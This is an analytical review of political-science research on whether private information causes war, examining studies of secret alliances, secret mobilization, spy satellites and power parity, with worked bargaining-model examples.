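A state that signs a pact in order to start a war will usually start it soon. Leaving out recent signers removes about a quarter of the extra risk, so quick wars like the one in 1859 probably don't explain most of the association. This check is less able to rule out hostility that lasts for decades, or a planned war that the allies keep postponing. The drop is also hard to interpret because, if secrets tend to leak with time, recent pacts are the best kept, and leaving them out should weaken the association even if hidden strength fully explains it.

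Counting only defensive pacts removes treaties whose members explicitly agreed to attack someone. However, a government that expects to be attacked will want a defensive pact, so this check addresses only half of the objection. A treaty worded as defensive can also be part of a plan for war. The treaty of 1859 promised French help if Austria committed an act of aggression, and the allies then tried to provoke one.

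The check also leaves out much of what made secret pacts distinctive. In their working paper *Learning to be Secret*, Millard and Sobecki analyse alliance texts from 1816 to 1995. They argue that states use secret pacts to divide territory and other prizes, and find that defensive alliances are less likely than others to be secret.

Another possible explanation is that states seeking allies of any kind are more likely to get into disputes. When the analysis is restricted to pairs with alliances, the coefficient hardly changes, which is good evidence that alliance-seeking in general does not explain the result. But a government's choice between a secret alliance and a public one may depend on its plans, and this comparison does not account for that choice.

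### Why are pacts aimed at someone else more dangerous?

In the last two rows of the table, Bas and Schub find a larger coefficient for opponents at whom the secret pact was *not* aimed than for its targets. This is the strangest result in the table, because if states signed secret pacts to prepare for a fight with a particular enemy, the extra disputes should be with that enemy. It counts against the simplest version of the selection argument and against Millard's account of failed bargaining with a target.

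This is also hard to reconcile with the hidden-strength explanation, because hidden strength should matter most when the secret pact is aimed at the opponent. Suppose B has a secret ally against C. The ally has not promised to help B against A, so B should not expect to do much better in a war with A.

Two additions to the theory would help. First, the target of a secret pact has the most reason to suspect or uncover it, so the pact may surprise other states more than it surprises the target. Second, an ally on one frontier frees troops for another, which could strengthen B against A even if the ally never fights A. Both additions are plausible but need separate evidence, such as records showing that targets were better informed than bystanders.

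A simpler reading is that states with secret allies tend to be quarrelsome. They would have more disputes with all countries, including those their treaties do not concern, which explains why the coefficient for untargeted opponents is well above zero. If secret allies are only a sign of quarrelsomeness, having one will predict disputes, but the ally's strength will matter little. This fits the weak results for the continuous measure of optimism, which loses statistical significance in some checks.

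Quarrelsomeness alone does not explain why the coefficient is *smaller* for targets, though. Perhaps targets heard about the pact and became more cautious. The gap may also be due to chance. The interval around the main estimate implies a standard error of about 0.13, and an estimate from only some of the pacts is less precise. On a rough calculation, the gap of 0.52 has a standard error of nearly 0.3 and a 95 percent interval from about zero to 1.1. The safest conclusion is that untargeted pacts are associated with at least as many disputes as targeted ones, which is still a problem for the hidden-strength explanation.

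### Which states sign secret pacts?

Bas and Schub acknowledge that they have no theory of who signs secret pacts. This is a serious gap, because a researcher who doesn't know why states choose secrecy cannot know which other differences between states to take into account. Scholars have since proposed theories that have different implications for the result.

If Kuo is right that governments hide treaties mainly to keep existing allies content, the bias may be mild, because a secret pact would not then indicate that a fight was coming. But Kuo's work suggests that secrecy coincided with other features of an era's diplomacy. In any year, according to *Following the Leader*, 75 percent of states pursued the same alliance strategy. In the late nineteenth century, that strategy combined secrecy with narrow commitments, frequent changes of partner and agreements on who would gain what. From the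 Franco-Prussian War until 1907, no alliance had a permanent body to coordinate its members, whereas about four in five had one between 1815 and 1866. An analysis that pools all these decades may attribute to secrecy some disputes that had more to do with unstable alliances or imperial rivalry. Comparing pairs with and without secret allies in the same year would reduce this problem.

Bils and Smith trace secret pacts to uncertainty about which states are friends and which are adversaries. That uncertainty could lead to disputes by itself, because a government that misjudges who will side with its opponent may demand too much. The secret pacts and the disputes would then have the same cause. The informational explanation of war could still be correct, but governments would be uncertain about other states' loyalties, and the hidden forces that Bas and Schub add up would be a by-product of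 that uncertainty.

### Other effects of having a secret ally

Even if states acquired secret allies at random, those allies might lead to conflict for reasons unrelated to a rival's ignorance. Lindsey also raises this objection and applies it equally to Lai's study of secret mobilization.

A secret alliance can also lead to war because it has a time limit. In April 1866 Prussia signed a secret treaty under which Italy would join a war against Austria only if Prussia started one within three months. Prussia went to war in June. It might not have had an ally by the autumn, and Austria could not easily promise to treat a weaker Prussia as generously later on. This commitment problem would have existed even if Austria had known the treaty's full terms. A state whose secret alliance is likely to leak may also want to act early, before its rival can find an ally of its own.

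Lindsey goes further and argues that researchers cannot test mutual optimism and commitment problems separately in studies of states. That may be too pessimistic, because the two mechanisms imply different outcomes once a secret leaks, and historians can date some leaks. But the criticism holds for Bas and Schub's data, which record when pacts existed but not when rivals found out about them.

Lindsey's remaining criticism is that a secret ally might make the state that has it overconfident. Under the informational explanation, the state judges the balance of power correctly, and its uninformed rival underestimates that state's strength. Either error could lead to war by making the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. But only the rival's error fits Fearon's argument, in which leaders reason well from what they know, while overconfidence belongs with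 the national moods that Blainey emphasized.

The results of wars could separate the two explanations. In the earlier example, B had a secret ally and put its own chance of winning at 0.6, while A thought the sides were even. States in B's position should win about 60 percent of their wars if B is right, and fewer if the ally has only made B overconfident. But it would take about 190 wars to reliably distinguish a 60 percent success rate from a 50 percent one. Optimistic pairs had only about 87 disputes on Bas and Schub's estimates, and most disputes stop short of war. Lindsey turns to naval battles partly because their outcomes are easier to study.

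### Gaps in the record

Historians can study only the secret treaties that eventually became public, and wars helped to expose them. The Bolsheviks published the tsar's secret treaties in 1917, and the fall of the German and Austro-Hungarian empires a year later opened many more files. A government that stayed out of major wars had a better chance of keeping its files closed. If the pacts missing from the data belonged mostly to peaceful states, the known ones will make secret pacts look more dangerous than they were.

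Public treaties with secret clauses cause an error in the other direction, which is small if few pairs in the comparison group had such treaties. If a quarter did, and those pairs had the same 4.3 percent risk as the optimistic pairs, the true gap would be 2.1 percentage points, rather than the 1.6 that Bas and Schub report. No good estimate exists for either error, so it is unclear which is larger.

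Bas and Schub found an association between secret alliances and militarized disputes, which Lindsey describes as an association with *war*. Secret allies could lead to more threats and shows of force without leading to more wars. The data include so few disputes that an estimate for wars alone would be very imprecise.

### Secrecy as a choice

Selection would be a problem even with perfect records, because states choose how much to hide. In the models in Meirowitz and Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, neither state starts with private information. Secrets arise when the states decide how much to invest in their militaries before they bargain.

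A variation on the example from the first section shows why. Suppose B starts out weak and can become strong by arming at a cost of 0.1, and A can't see whether B has armed. If A were sure that B would stay weak, it would offer 0.3, but B could then do better by arming and fighting, which is worth 0.6 minus the 0.1 it spent. If A were sure that B would arm, it would offer 0.6, but B could then save the 0.1 by not arming and still accept the offer. B therefore can't be relied on either to arm or to stay weak.

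In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize. B arms 60 percent of the time, so A expects to do equally well with either offer. A makes the generous offer two-thirds of the time, so B expects to do equally well whether or not it arms. War occurs when B is armed and receives the low offer, which happens 20 percent of the time.

If arming costs B only 0.05, B still arms 60 percent of the time, because A's dilemma is the same. But A now makes the generous offer five times in six, and war occurs only 10 percent of the time, half as often as before. Hidden strength is equally common in both situations. The difference in war comes from the cost of arming, which a measure of hidden strength doesn't include.

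In both situations an armed B is more likely to fight than an unarmed one, so a study like Bas and Schub's should find an association if it compares states in similar circumstances. The size of the association depends on the cost of arming. An armed B fights one time in three when arming costs 0.1, and one time in six when it costs 0.05. Bas and Schub's estimate is an average over whatever conditions led states to choose secrecy between 1816 and 1923, and it could be quite different for states that face other costs.

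### Doubts about what the enemy knows

A state may also be unsure how much its rival has found out. Political scientists call uncertainty about another side's beliefs, rather than its strength, higher-order uncertainty. Thomas Chadefaux's *What the Enemy Knows* deals with this problem, which the measure of optimism does not capture.

Suppose B has a secret ally and believes its chance of winning is 0.6. A has discovered the ally and quietly improved its defences, so B's real chance is 0.5. If war costs each side 0.1, B would accept a settlement worth 0.4 if it knew about the defences, but would demand at least 0.5 if it didn't. A knows how strong both sides are and is unsure only whether B has noticed the improved defences.

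A can offer B 0.5 and keep 0.5 for certain. If A offers 0.4 instead, it keeps 0.6 if B knows about the defences, but if B doesn't know, the result is a war worth 0.4 to A. The lower offer is better for A on average, despite the risk of war, if A thinks B is more likely than not to know.

Bas and Schub's data would show a state with a secret ally, B, going to war with a rival, A, that supposedly knew nothing about the alliance. In fact A knew about it, and B didn't know that A knew. A secret treaty is reasonable evidence that one government tried to hide something, weaker evidence of what the other government believed, and much weaker evidence of what each thought the other believed.

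### How well would the result survive a reanalysis?

Bas and Schub's data are public, but no one appears to have published a replication or reanalysis of their study. Kuo and Millard have since analysed secret alliances statistically, mainly to explain why states form and keep them.

A reanalysis would need to recheck the margin of error. Bas and Schub allow for observations of the same pair of states being related across years, but different pairs can also be related because they share a member. A state's disputes with six rivals may all reflect the same leader or domestic crisis, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence.

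This problem can be large in conflict data. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) re-examines a well-known analysis of militarized disputes between 1885 and 1991. Allowing for correlation between pairs that share a member made the standard errors considerably larger than allowing only for repeated observations of each pair. One of the original findings, on international organizations, was no longer statistically significant at a conventional level.

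Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021), in *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, applied the same kind of correction to every empirical article that used data on pairs and appeared in *International Organization* between January 2014 and January 2020. Published standard errors for the main variables were on average about half as large as the corrected ones. Even so, 67 percent of the statistically significant findings remained significant.

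Bas and Schub's study was not among those articles. If its standard error also doubled, from about 0.13 to 0.26, the 95 percent interval around the main coefficient of 0.48 would run from just below zero to 0.99. The data would be compatible with no association or with a rise of about 170 percent in the odds of a dispute. The estimate would not change, but it would no longer be clear that secret allies and disputes go together more often than by chance.

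Following the same pair of states over time would be more informative than correcting the margin of error. If hidden strength causes disputes, a pair should generally have more of them while the pact is secret than before it is signed or after it leaks. A pair that was simply quarrelsome would have frequent disputes throughout. Some treaties, including the Austro-German alliance, provide the dates needed for this comparison.

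## Do secret mobilization and better surveillance change the risk of conflict?

Crises are more likely to end in war when a state mobilizes its army in secret, and two states are less likely to have a deadly dispute when either has spy satellites. Both findings fit the informational explanation, since concealment should raise the risk of conflict and a better view of the rival should lower it. But both patterns could have other causes. States that mobilize in secret have often already decided to attack. Satellites make surprise attacks harder, which could prevent wars even between states that were never in doubt about each other's strength.

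### Secret mobilization

Lai (2004), in *The Effects of Different Types of Military Mobilization*, compared public and private mobilization during crises. States mobilize publicly to show an opponent that they are serious and so get a better deal, and privately to keep the advantage of surprise. Lai used the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data, which cover crises since the end of the First World War, and found that private mobilization made war more likely.

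Much like Japan in 1904, a state that mobilizes secretly would lose its advantage by proving that it has one. Its opponent bargains as if the advantage did not exist and offers too little.

But Lai's theory starts from states that prefer a military solution to a diplomatic one, for instance because they don't trust any future agreement or expect to gain more by winning, so it doesn't require the opponent to offer too little. In this account "one state is committed to conflict" and the other gets no warning. The first state decides to fight before it mobilizes in secret, so even full discovery might not have prevented war. Lindsey raised the same selection problem about secret alliances. It is probably worse for secret mobilization, because a secret alliance can last for decades without a war, while few governments would secretly prepare an army for an attack they did not expect to make.

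States that want a deal can often show their strength. Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have revealed military secrets credibly and with little harm to their own side. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms. If states can often reveal their strength with so little harm, a government that hides a mobilization during a crisis may not want a deal.

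The result also depends on how researchers tell a secret mobilization from a public one. *Mobilization Follies in International Relations* (Travlos, 2019) reports that neither the ICB data nor the data on militarized disputes record whether a mobilization was secret or public, how long it lasted, or whether it was partial or full. Lai therefore worked from the ICB project's written accounts of each crisis. The writers of such accounts know how the crisis ended, and secret preparations are easier to find after a war than after a crisis that ended peacefully. Suppose 100 crises involved a secret mobilization and 40 of them ended in war. If the accounts mention the secrecy in 36 of the 40 wars but in only 30 of the 60 peaceful crises, secret mobilization will seem to lead to war about 55 percent of the time instead of 40.

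Travlos also points out that a state can hardly hide a call-up of large numbers of civilians, because it disrupts ordinary life. Secret mobilizations are therefore likely to rely on regular troops, who can attack sooner. Some of the difference that Lai found may come from the kind of force rather than from secrecy, and that part would remain even if the opponent had known about the mobilization.

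Open mobilization also carries a risk of war. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) explains that mobilizing costs money whatever happens next and also raises a state's chance of winning. The extra strength can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other. Travlos describes work by Tarar in which an opponent attacks early if mobilization would shift power by more than the two sides together would lose by fighting. Making the mobilization public doesn't solve this commitment problem. In the earlier example, where each side loses 0.1 by fighting, a rise of more than 0.2 in one side's chance of winning would be enough to trigger an attack.

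Weak Balkan states sometimes mobilized openly, hoping the great powers would press their opponent to concede. This worked for Greece over Thessaly in 1880–81, but Greece ended up in a losing war in 1897, and Serbia had to back down in 1909 after mobilizing during the Bosnian crisis. Lai finds that secret mobilization is more dangerous than open mobilization, which is different from finding that it is more dangerous than not mobilizing.

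### Spy satellites and deadly disputes

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied how reconnaissance satellites relate to conflict between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Militarized disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the difference was especially large when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they add that the finding on attacks against satellite owners holds after accounting for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

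This result is not quite the opposite of Lai's, because Lai looked at states already in a crisis, where war is a real possibility, whereas most pairs of states in most years have nothing to fight about. *Revenge of the Experts*, an IGCC article on conflict forecasting, warns against confusing these two baselines. Satellites could prevent many crises but do nothing to calm the ones that still start, and secret mobilization could make crises much more dangerous while accounting for few of the world's wars.

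Very few states had spy satellites for most of the period. The United States had them from 1960, the Soviet Union from 1962 and China from 1975. France and Israel followed in 1995, and India, Japan, Germany and Italy acquired them in the next decade. Wilson (2021) cites a US Air Force count of 38 countries in 2018, but that figure includes civilian Earth-observation satellites.

The finding about pairs of states that both had satellites therefore rests on only three pairs before 1995: the United States and the Soviet Union, the United States and China, and the Soviet Union and China. All three states also had nuclear weapons, another obvious reason to avoid a deadly dispute. Until Japan launched its first spy satellites in 2003, nearly every state that had its own was a nuclear power. A statistical control for nuclear weapons can separate their effect from that of satellites only by relying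 on a few cases, such as Britain, which had the bomb but depended on American satellites, or the superpowers in the 1950s, before they had spy satellites.

Commercial imagery could provide better evidence because it gives states without rockets or bombs a view from space. A limited test by Early and Gartzke suggests that it also reduces the risk of attack. But their data include only about a decade in which good commercial images were widely available, which is short for a study of such rare events.

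### Less surprise or less ignorance?

Satellites might reduce conflict by making surprise attacks harder, even if they reveal nothing new about either side's strength. Suppose A and B both know that each would have an even chance in an ordinary war, and that a surprise attack would raise the attacker's chance to 0.65. If the prize is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, attacking first is worth 0.55 to either side. No division of the prize gives both sides 0.55, so each has reason to strike first, although neither has private information.

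Now suppose both states get satellites, and a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance only to 0.55. Attacking first is now worth 0.45, so any split that gives each side at least 0.45 will keep the peace. This solves a commitment problem, because neither state has to rely on the other's promise not to strike first.

Early and Gartzke emphasize this mechanism most. They point out that satellites, unlike human spies and computer intrusions, keep working after the other side finds out about them. A would-be attacker knows that its target is watching, and the target has less reason to strike first out of fear.

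Early and Gartzke find fewer serious disputes when the potential attacker has satellites. This fits the informational explanation better than one based only on surprise, because a state that can count its rival's tanks is less likely to demand too much. If satellites reduced disputes only by preventing surprise, it should matter which side has them, since a target's satellites give it warning but an attacker's do not warn anyone else and might help it plan. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes* notes that Iraq was buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

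They also suggest that opponents make concessions instead of fighting because an attacker's satellites are an advantage everyone can see. But in the bargaining model, a visible advantage only changes the terms of the deal. That would explain why satellites do not cause more wars, but not why there would be fewer. Nuclear weapons remain another possible explanation, since satellite owners that have them may be involved in fewer deadly disputes, whether as attacker or target.

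The size of disputes could help show whether satellites reduce conflict by removing surprise or by correcting mistakes about strength. Satellites can see the tanks and troops that gather before an invasion, but a small raid doesn't require such a buildup. If satellites work by removing surprise, states should turn to smaller or more deniable operations, as Russia did in 2014 when it sent soldiers without insignia into Crimea. If they work by correcting mistakes about strength, small disputes should become less common too. Early and Gartzke's main result is about high-casualty disputes, so it doesn't rule out that some conflict changed form instead of disappearing.

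Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a difficult case for the theory. A few weeks earlier, Early and Gartzke argued in Good Authority that Russia could not surprise Ukraine, and that the size of the invasion it would need without surprise might make Putin hesitate. They were right that nobody could miss the buildup, but Russia invaded anyway.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is only one case, so it can't refute a claim about average risk, but it does show what satellites miss. Early and Gartzke had themselves written that imagery can show "what" a state is doing but not "why", and Russia denied to the end that it was planning to invade. Images also can't reveal skill, resolve or secret treaties. Russia couldn't learn from pictures of Ukrainian bases how well the Ukrainian army would fight, and it badly underestimated that army.

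Gartzke and Early later argued that satellite images were helping Ukrainian soldiers see where Russia was preparing to strike. Such help makes aggression less rewarding, but it can prevent a war only if a government considering an attack foresees it.

Satellites may also become less dependable. Burdette (2025) describes growing concern, since China tested an anti-satellite missile in 2007, that adversaries would attack American military satellites in a war. Early and Gartzke's argument assumes that states can rarely obstruct satellites without provoking a war, but that risk would do little to deter a state that has already decided to fight. If such a state could disable its rival's satellites first, surprise would become valuable again and the satellites would be tempting targets.

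### What allies know, and what their enemies don't

Allies have less need to spy on each other. Bearce, Flanagan and Floros (2006), in *Alliances, Internal Information, and Military Conflict Among Member-States*, argue that members of an alliance learn about one another's military strength and so are less likely to fight each other. They expect this to matter most when two members are about equally strong, because the result of a war is then hardest to predict. Their statistical results strongly support this pattern.

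The larger effect of alliances between equals is more informative than a finding that allies seldom fight. States choose their allies, and usually avoid sharing military details with a country they expect to attack, but friendship alone would not obviously explain why an alliance makes more difference between equals. However, only a larger *proportional* reduction in risk between equals would favour the argument about information. If equals have a 4 percent risk of conflict and unequal states 1 percent, an alliance that halves everyone's risk will cut it by two percentage points for equals and by half a point for the others, even though the proportional reduction is the same.

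Alliances may also reduce conflict by other means, such as promises not to attack and procedures for settling quarrels. To isolate the role of information, a researcher would need to compare alliances whose members only exchange promises with alliances whose members inspect each other's forces or plan together.

Outsiders can also be unsure whether an ally will fight, even if the alliance is public. DiLorenzo and Rooney (2018), in *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict*, studied what happens when an ally's leadership starts to depend on different domestic supporters. The ally's willingness to fight may change, and two rivals may judge its plans differently. Using disputes from 1920 to 2001, they found that conflict between rivals became more likely after such a change if only one of them was allied with that country. They found no such increase when both rivals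 were its allies. The effect was strongest and most consistent when the ally was not a democracy.

This study partly avoids the problem that secret treaties and secret mobilizations may be part of a plan for war, because rivals don't usually decide when an ally's government changes its supporters. The shared-ally comparison also makes a general period of upheaval a less likely explanation, since upheaval should affect both kinds of rivalry.

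But the change may reveal weakness instead of causing doubt. A government busy with a new coalition at home may be temporarily unable to help its ally, and the ally's rival may attack before it can help again. Suppose a state has a 0.4 chance of winning while its ally is distracted and 0.6 afterwards. Under Fearon's formula, with the same costs and weight on the future as before, the rival attacks at once, although both sides agree about the odds. This could also explain why non-democracies matter more, if changes of coalition are more disruptive there. A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by checking whether conflict also increases when the change plainly makes the ally *more* willing to help.

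### When states choose how much to learn

All these studies compare states that know more with states that know less. Gibilisco and colleagues warn that such comparisons are hard to interpret when states choose how much to learn. In their model, state B can spend resources to learn its own strength, and state A then makes an offer without knowing whether B has done so.

Suppose B's chance of winning could be anything from 0.35 to 0.65, with every value equally likely, and war costs each side 0.1. On average, war is worth 0.4 to B. The solution of the model then depends on what it costs B to learn:

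| B's cost of learning | How often B learns | A's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.45 | 33% |
| 0.03 | 90% | 0.42 | 40% |
| 0.04 | 0% | 0.40 | 0% |

When learning its chance of winning costs B 0.04, B stays uninformed, and A can offer exactly what war is worth to B on average. When learning costs 0.01, B always finds out. A raises its offer to allow for a stronger opponent, and war occurs only if B discovers that its chance of winning is above 0.55. At 0.03, B sometimes stays uninformed, so A can make a lower offer, but an informed B rejects that offer more often. As the cost rises from 0.01 to 0.03 (the first two rows of the table), private information therefore becomes less common, but war becomes more common.

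Ignorance can also cause war directly when the initial uncertainty is larger. If B's chance of winning could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, A may offer 0.3, which is A's best offer if B knows its own strength. But if B has not checked its strength, it values war at 0.4, so it rejects the offer and fights. Had it checked, there was a one-in-three chance that it would have found itself weak enough to accept.

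The model does not describe satellites directly, because satellites show a state its *rival's* strength. Satellites are also visible to others, which removes some of the doubt about who has looked. One of the model's results mildly supports Early and Gartzke. Greater initial uncertainty about relative power never makes war less likely in the model, whereas greater uncertainty about the costs of war sometimes does, and satellites show power better than they show costs. Still, the reversal in the table occurs when all the uncertainty is about power, because it comes from the cost of learning.

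A similar reversal can occur with satellites for a simpler reason. In the first section's example, A doesn't know whether B is weak or strong. Suppose A can buy a satellite for 0.04 that reveals B's type half the time and nothing otherwise. If A thinks the two types are equally likely, the satellite raises A's expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.50 before subtracting its price, so A buys it, and the risk of war falls from 50 to 25 percent. If A is already 95 percent sure that B is weak, the satellite adds only 0.005, so A doesn't buy it and faces a 5 percent risk of war. A researcher comparing the two cases would find that the state with the satellite fought five times as often, even though the satellite had halved its risk.

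Early and Gartzke found less conflict among satellite owners, so this kind of selection would mean that satellites prevent more conflict than the estimate suggests. The superpowers did build theirs because they feared each other. But satellites are expensive, and a state that can afford them may be one that few others would dare to attack. In that case, the estimate overstates how much conflict satellites prevent. Controlling for rivalry and power reduces both problems but doesn't remove them, because neither measures how much a government expected to gain from better surveillance.

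Launch failures would offer a fairer comparison, because they leave a government without the satellite surveillance it had planned. The United States lost two reconnaissance satellites this way in 1985 and 1986. But launch failures and deadly disputes are both too rare for a comparison to show much.

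## Do evenly matched states fight more because they know less about each other?

Nobody has shown that they do. Several statistical studies have found more disputes between states of about equal strength than between unequal ones. Some researchers explain this by saying that equals know less about each other, but they usually assume this instead of measuring it. The few direct measurements give the assumption only weak support, and the link between equality and disputes is also fragile.

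Researchers assume that private information is greatest at power parity, meaning near equality of measured capabilities, because direct evidence is scarce. Records of secret treaties and spy satellites cover few states and few decades, whereas CINC scores go back to 1816. If the assumption holds, researchers can test the informational explanation over two centuries without knowing what states concealed. Slantchev used parity in this way to study how long wars last.

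### Why equals might know less

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, used a bargaining game much like the one in the first section to argue that when two states are about equally strong, the challenger is most uncertain about the minimum the defender will accept.

Reed's argument requires that the defender know something the challenger doesn't, and that this gap be widest between equals. It can sound like the truism that an even contest is hard to predict, but both sides share that uncertainty about the outcome, and it leaves them as much room for a deal as they would have in a lopsided contest.

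For example, suppose A knows the size of B's army but not its quality, and B's forces could be anywhere from half to twice as effective as their size suggests. War costs each side 0.1, and A considers every chance of winning in the resulting range equally likely.

| A's forces compared with B's | B's chance of winning | Width of the range | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.33 | 40% |
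| Three times as large | 0.14 to 0.40 | 0.26 | 22% |
| Nine times as large | 0.05 to 0.18 | 0.13 | 0% |

A knows equally little about the quality of B's army in all three rows. But quality matters most when the armies are about the same size, so A's ignorance is most dangerous then. When A's army is nine times as large, the range is so narrow that A does best to make an offer that even the strongest B will accept.

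The pattern reverses when the secret is an ally. In the earlier example, a secret ally with a CINC score of 0.05 raised B's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.60 when A and B had 0.10 each. If A has 0.18 and B has only 0.02, the same ally raises B's chance from 0.10 to 0.28. A's doubt about the ally therefore matters more when B is weak. The bargaining model alone does not determine whether private information is greatest between equals, because that depends on what states are hiding.

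### Reading ignorance from unexplained variance

Reed tested whether parity makes conflict harder to predict, whereas researchers usually test whether it makes conflict more likely. Reed used a variant of probit, a method similar to logit. Probit combines the known factors, such as distance and type of government, into a score for each pair of states. In the model, conflict occurs if the score plus a random disturbance is above zero.

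The disturbance stands for everything the researcher hasn't measured. Ordinary probit assumes that it has the same spread for every pair. Reed let the spread depend on the balance of power, so that

P(conflict) = Φ(score / σ),

where σ is the spread of the disturbance and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell-shaped normal curve. A variance effect is a change in σ. If σ is larger near parity, the known factors are a poorer guide to which equal pairs will fight.

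A larger σ also makes conflict more common, because most pairs have a score far below zero and only an unusually large disturbance can push them into a dispute. A variance effect is therefore easy to confuse with an ordinary increase in risk. In the hypothetical figures below, distant states have a score of −2, neighbours have a score of −1, and σ is 1 for unequal pairs. The last two columns are based on different explanations of why equal pairs fight more.

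| | Unequal pairs | Equal pairs, if σ is 1.25 | Equal pairs, if the score is 0.4 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant states | 2.3% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Neighbours | 15.9% | 21.2% | 27.4% |

The two accounts predict the same risk for distant states, so researchers can distinguish them only by looking at neighbours. If parity increases σ, being neighbours multiplies an equal pair's risk by less than four, compared with about five if parity simply raises the score. To detect a variance effect, a researcher has to find that factors such as distance are less closely related to conflict when states are equal.

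Reed interpreted the variance as a sign of private information. If a researcher knows as much as the challenger, then when the challenger gambles on a low offer, neither can tell whether the defender is strong and will fight. The less the challenger knows, the less of the pattern of conflict the researcher can explain. Reed concluded from the estimates that information gaps are greatest near parity and make militarized conflict more likely.

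But the disturbance also includes whatever the researcher leaves out, even if both governments knew it. For example, two governments may both know exactly how angry their publics are about a border, while the researcher has no measure of that anger. If it varies more among equal pairs than among unequal ones, σ will be larger near parity even if neither government is hiding anything.

Errors in measuring power could have the same effect. Suppose in the first table, both governments know the quality of B's army and only the researcher doesn't. Among pairs that look equal, B's real chance of winning runs from 0.33 to 0.67, while among pairs that look nine to one, it varies much less. If conflict depends on the real balance, the researcher will make larger errors about the pairs that look equal. A variance effect is good evidence that researchers know less about equal pairs, but much weaker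 evidence that the two governments know less about each other.

### Measuring uncertainty separately

A fairer test would measure uncertainty and then check whether it is greatest between equals. Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, noted that researchers treat uncertainty about military power as an important cause of conflict but say little about where it comes from. They built new measures of it from published estimates of countries' military capabilities. Disagreement between such estimates can reveal uncertainty. If one reference work gives an army 200,000 soldiers and another gives it 300,000, outsiders evidently don't know its size.

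Kaplow and Gartzke argue that uncertainty about a state depends partly on the state itself and partly on its strategic environment. A closed government that publishes no military figures is hard for every other country to assess, whether that country is its equal or a hundred times weaker. This weakens parity as a stand-in for uncertainty, because parity differs with each rival. If most uncertainty comes from the state being assessed, researchers would learn more by measuring how secretive each government is than by measuring the balance of power between two of them.

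Published estimates cover what outsiders can count, so they could agree about an army's size while everyone misjudged how well it would fight. Several may also agree only because they were copied from the same source. And a government with spies or satellites may know much more than any reference work contains.

Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, studied 188 US National Intelligence Estimates, which are joint assessments by the American intelligence agencies for senior policymakers. Irajpanah used sentiment analysis, which scores the tone of a text from its words, and a form of topic modelling that sorts text by subject with the help of keywords the researcher chooses.

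According to Irajpanah, informational theories hold that *unequal* adversaries generate more uncertainty than equal ones, the reverse of Reed's assumption. The secret-ally example above can lead to that prediction, and so can uncertainty about resolve. A much stronger state may have little doubt that it would win but no idea how much punishment its opponent would take before giving in, as the United States discovered in Vietnam.

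The analysts presented equal adversaries as at least as uncertain as unequal ones, and as more threatening. This counts against the prediction that Irajpanah tested, but it supports Reed only weakly, because there may be no difference in uncertainty at all. In that case, parity would be useless as a measure of uncertainty.

The result may also arise because analysts hedge more when a mistake would be more serious, and misjudging a superpower's missiles is far more serious than misjudging a small state's infantry. Irajpanah suggests that the psychology of judging uncertainty could explain why analysts' perceptions depart from the theory. The United States has also had very few equals since it began producing these estimates in 1950. Comparing equal and unequal adversaries therefore largely means comparing the Soviet Union, which was unusually secretive as well as strong, with everyone else.

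Still, analysts' stated doubts are relevant even when exaggerated, because leaders bargain based on what they believe. A better test would compare analysts' confidence with their accuracy. If they were unsure about evenly matched states but usually right, parity would be associated more with caution than with ignorance.

### How well does CINC measure strength?

Studies of parity also depend on knowing which states were evenly matched. The usual measure is the capability ratio, one state's CINC score divided by the pair's combined score. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) found this ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting who wins militarized disputes.

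Much of the capability ratio's failure to predict who wins disputes comes from its formula and not from hidden strength. The informational explanation might seem to imply this failure, because if states settle whenever visible strength makes the result obvious, only the hard cases become disputes, and visible strength will be a poor guide to who wins them. But Carroll and Kenkel used the same underlying data to predict outcomes about ten times as well as the ratio. They gave the components of CINC separately to a combination of machine-learning models, which learned from past disputes how each component related to the result. The resulting measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, estimates how a dispute between any two states would end.

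Because CINC is a simple average, a large population counts as much as a large military budget. China had a much higher score than Japan in 1894, mainly because of its population, but Japan won the war that began that year. The quality of the data also varies. Identifiable sources support 95 percent of the figures for energy use, but only 44 percent of the figures for iron and steel come directly from a source. The figures for troops and military spending have no quality codes.

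DOE scores also have weaknesses. They may still predict poorly, because the measure they improve on tenfold barely beats guessing. The models were trained only on disputes that happened, which may not be a reliable guide to how others would have ended. They were also trained on two centuries of history at once, so the score for a pair of states in 1850 can reflect later disputes that no government could yet have known about. Even if the score is a good estimate of the real balance, it may therefore be a poor estimate of what leaders thought the balance was.

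Replacing the ratio with DOE scores can change conclusions about power. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 analysis by Reed and three colleagues, *War, Power, and Bargaining*, which studied how power relates to conflict when states also differ in how much they benefit from the status quo. Contrary to the original conclusions, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with fewer benefits had a preponderance of power, not when the two states were evenly matched.

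They also repeated 18 other studies that used power only as a control, and the new measure usually improved the fit. A better fit doesn't mean those studies reached the wrong conclusions. Reed's 2003 article was not among the 19 studies repeated, so this exercise doesn't show that its variance effect would disappear. But many of the pairs classified as equal using the ratio probably weren't, which is a serious problem for a result that depends on how equal pairs behave.

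The same weakness affects Bas and Schub's measure of optimism, and adding up allies' scores introduces another error. According to *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, a summary of research by Kenkel and Ramsay, allies may leave the fighting to one another, so a coalition's strength is not just the sum of its members' capabilities. A secret ally may therefore add much less strength than its score indicates.

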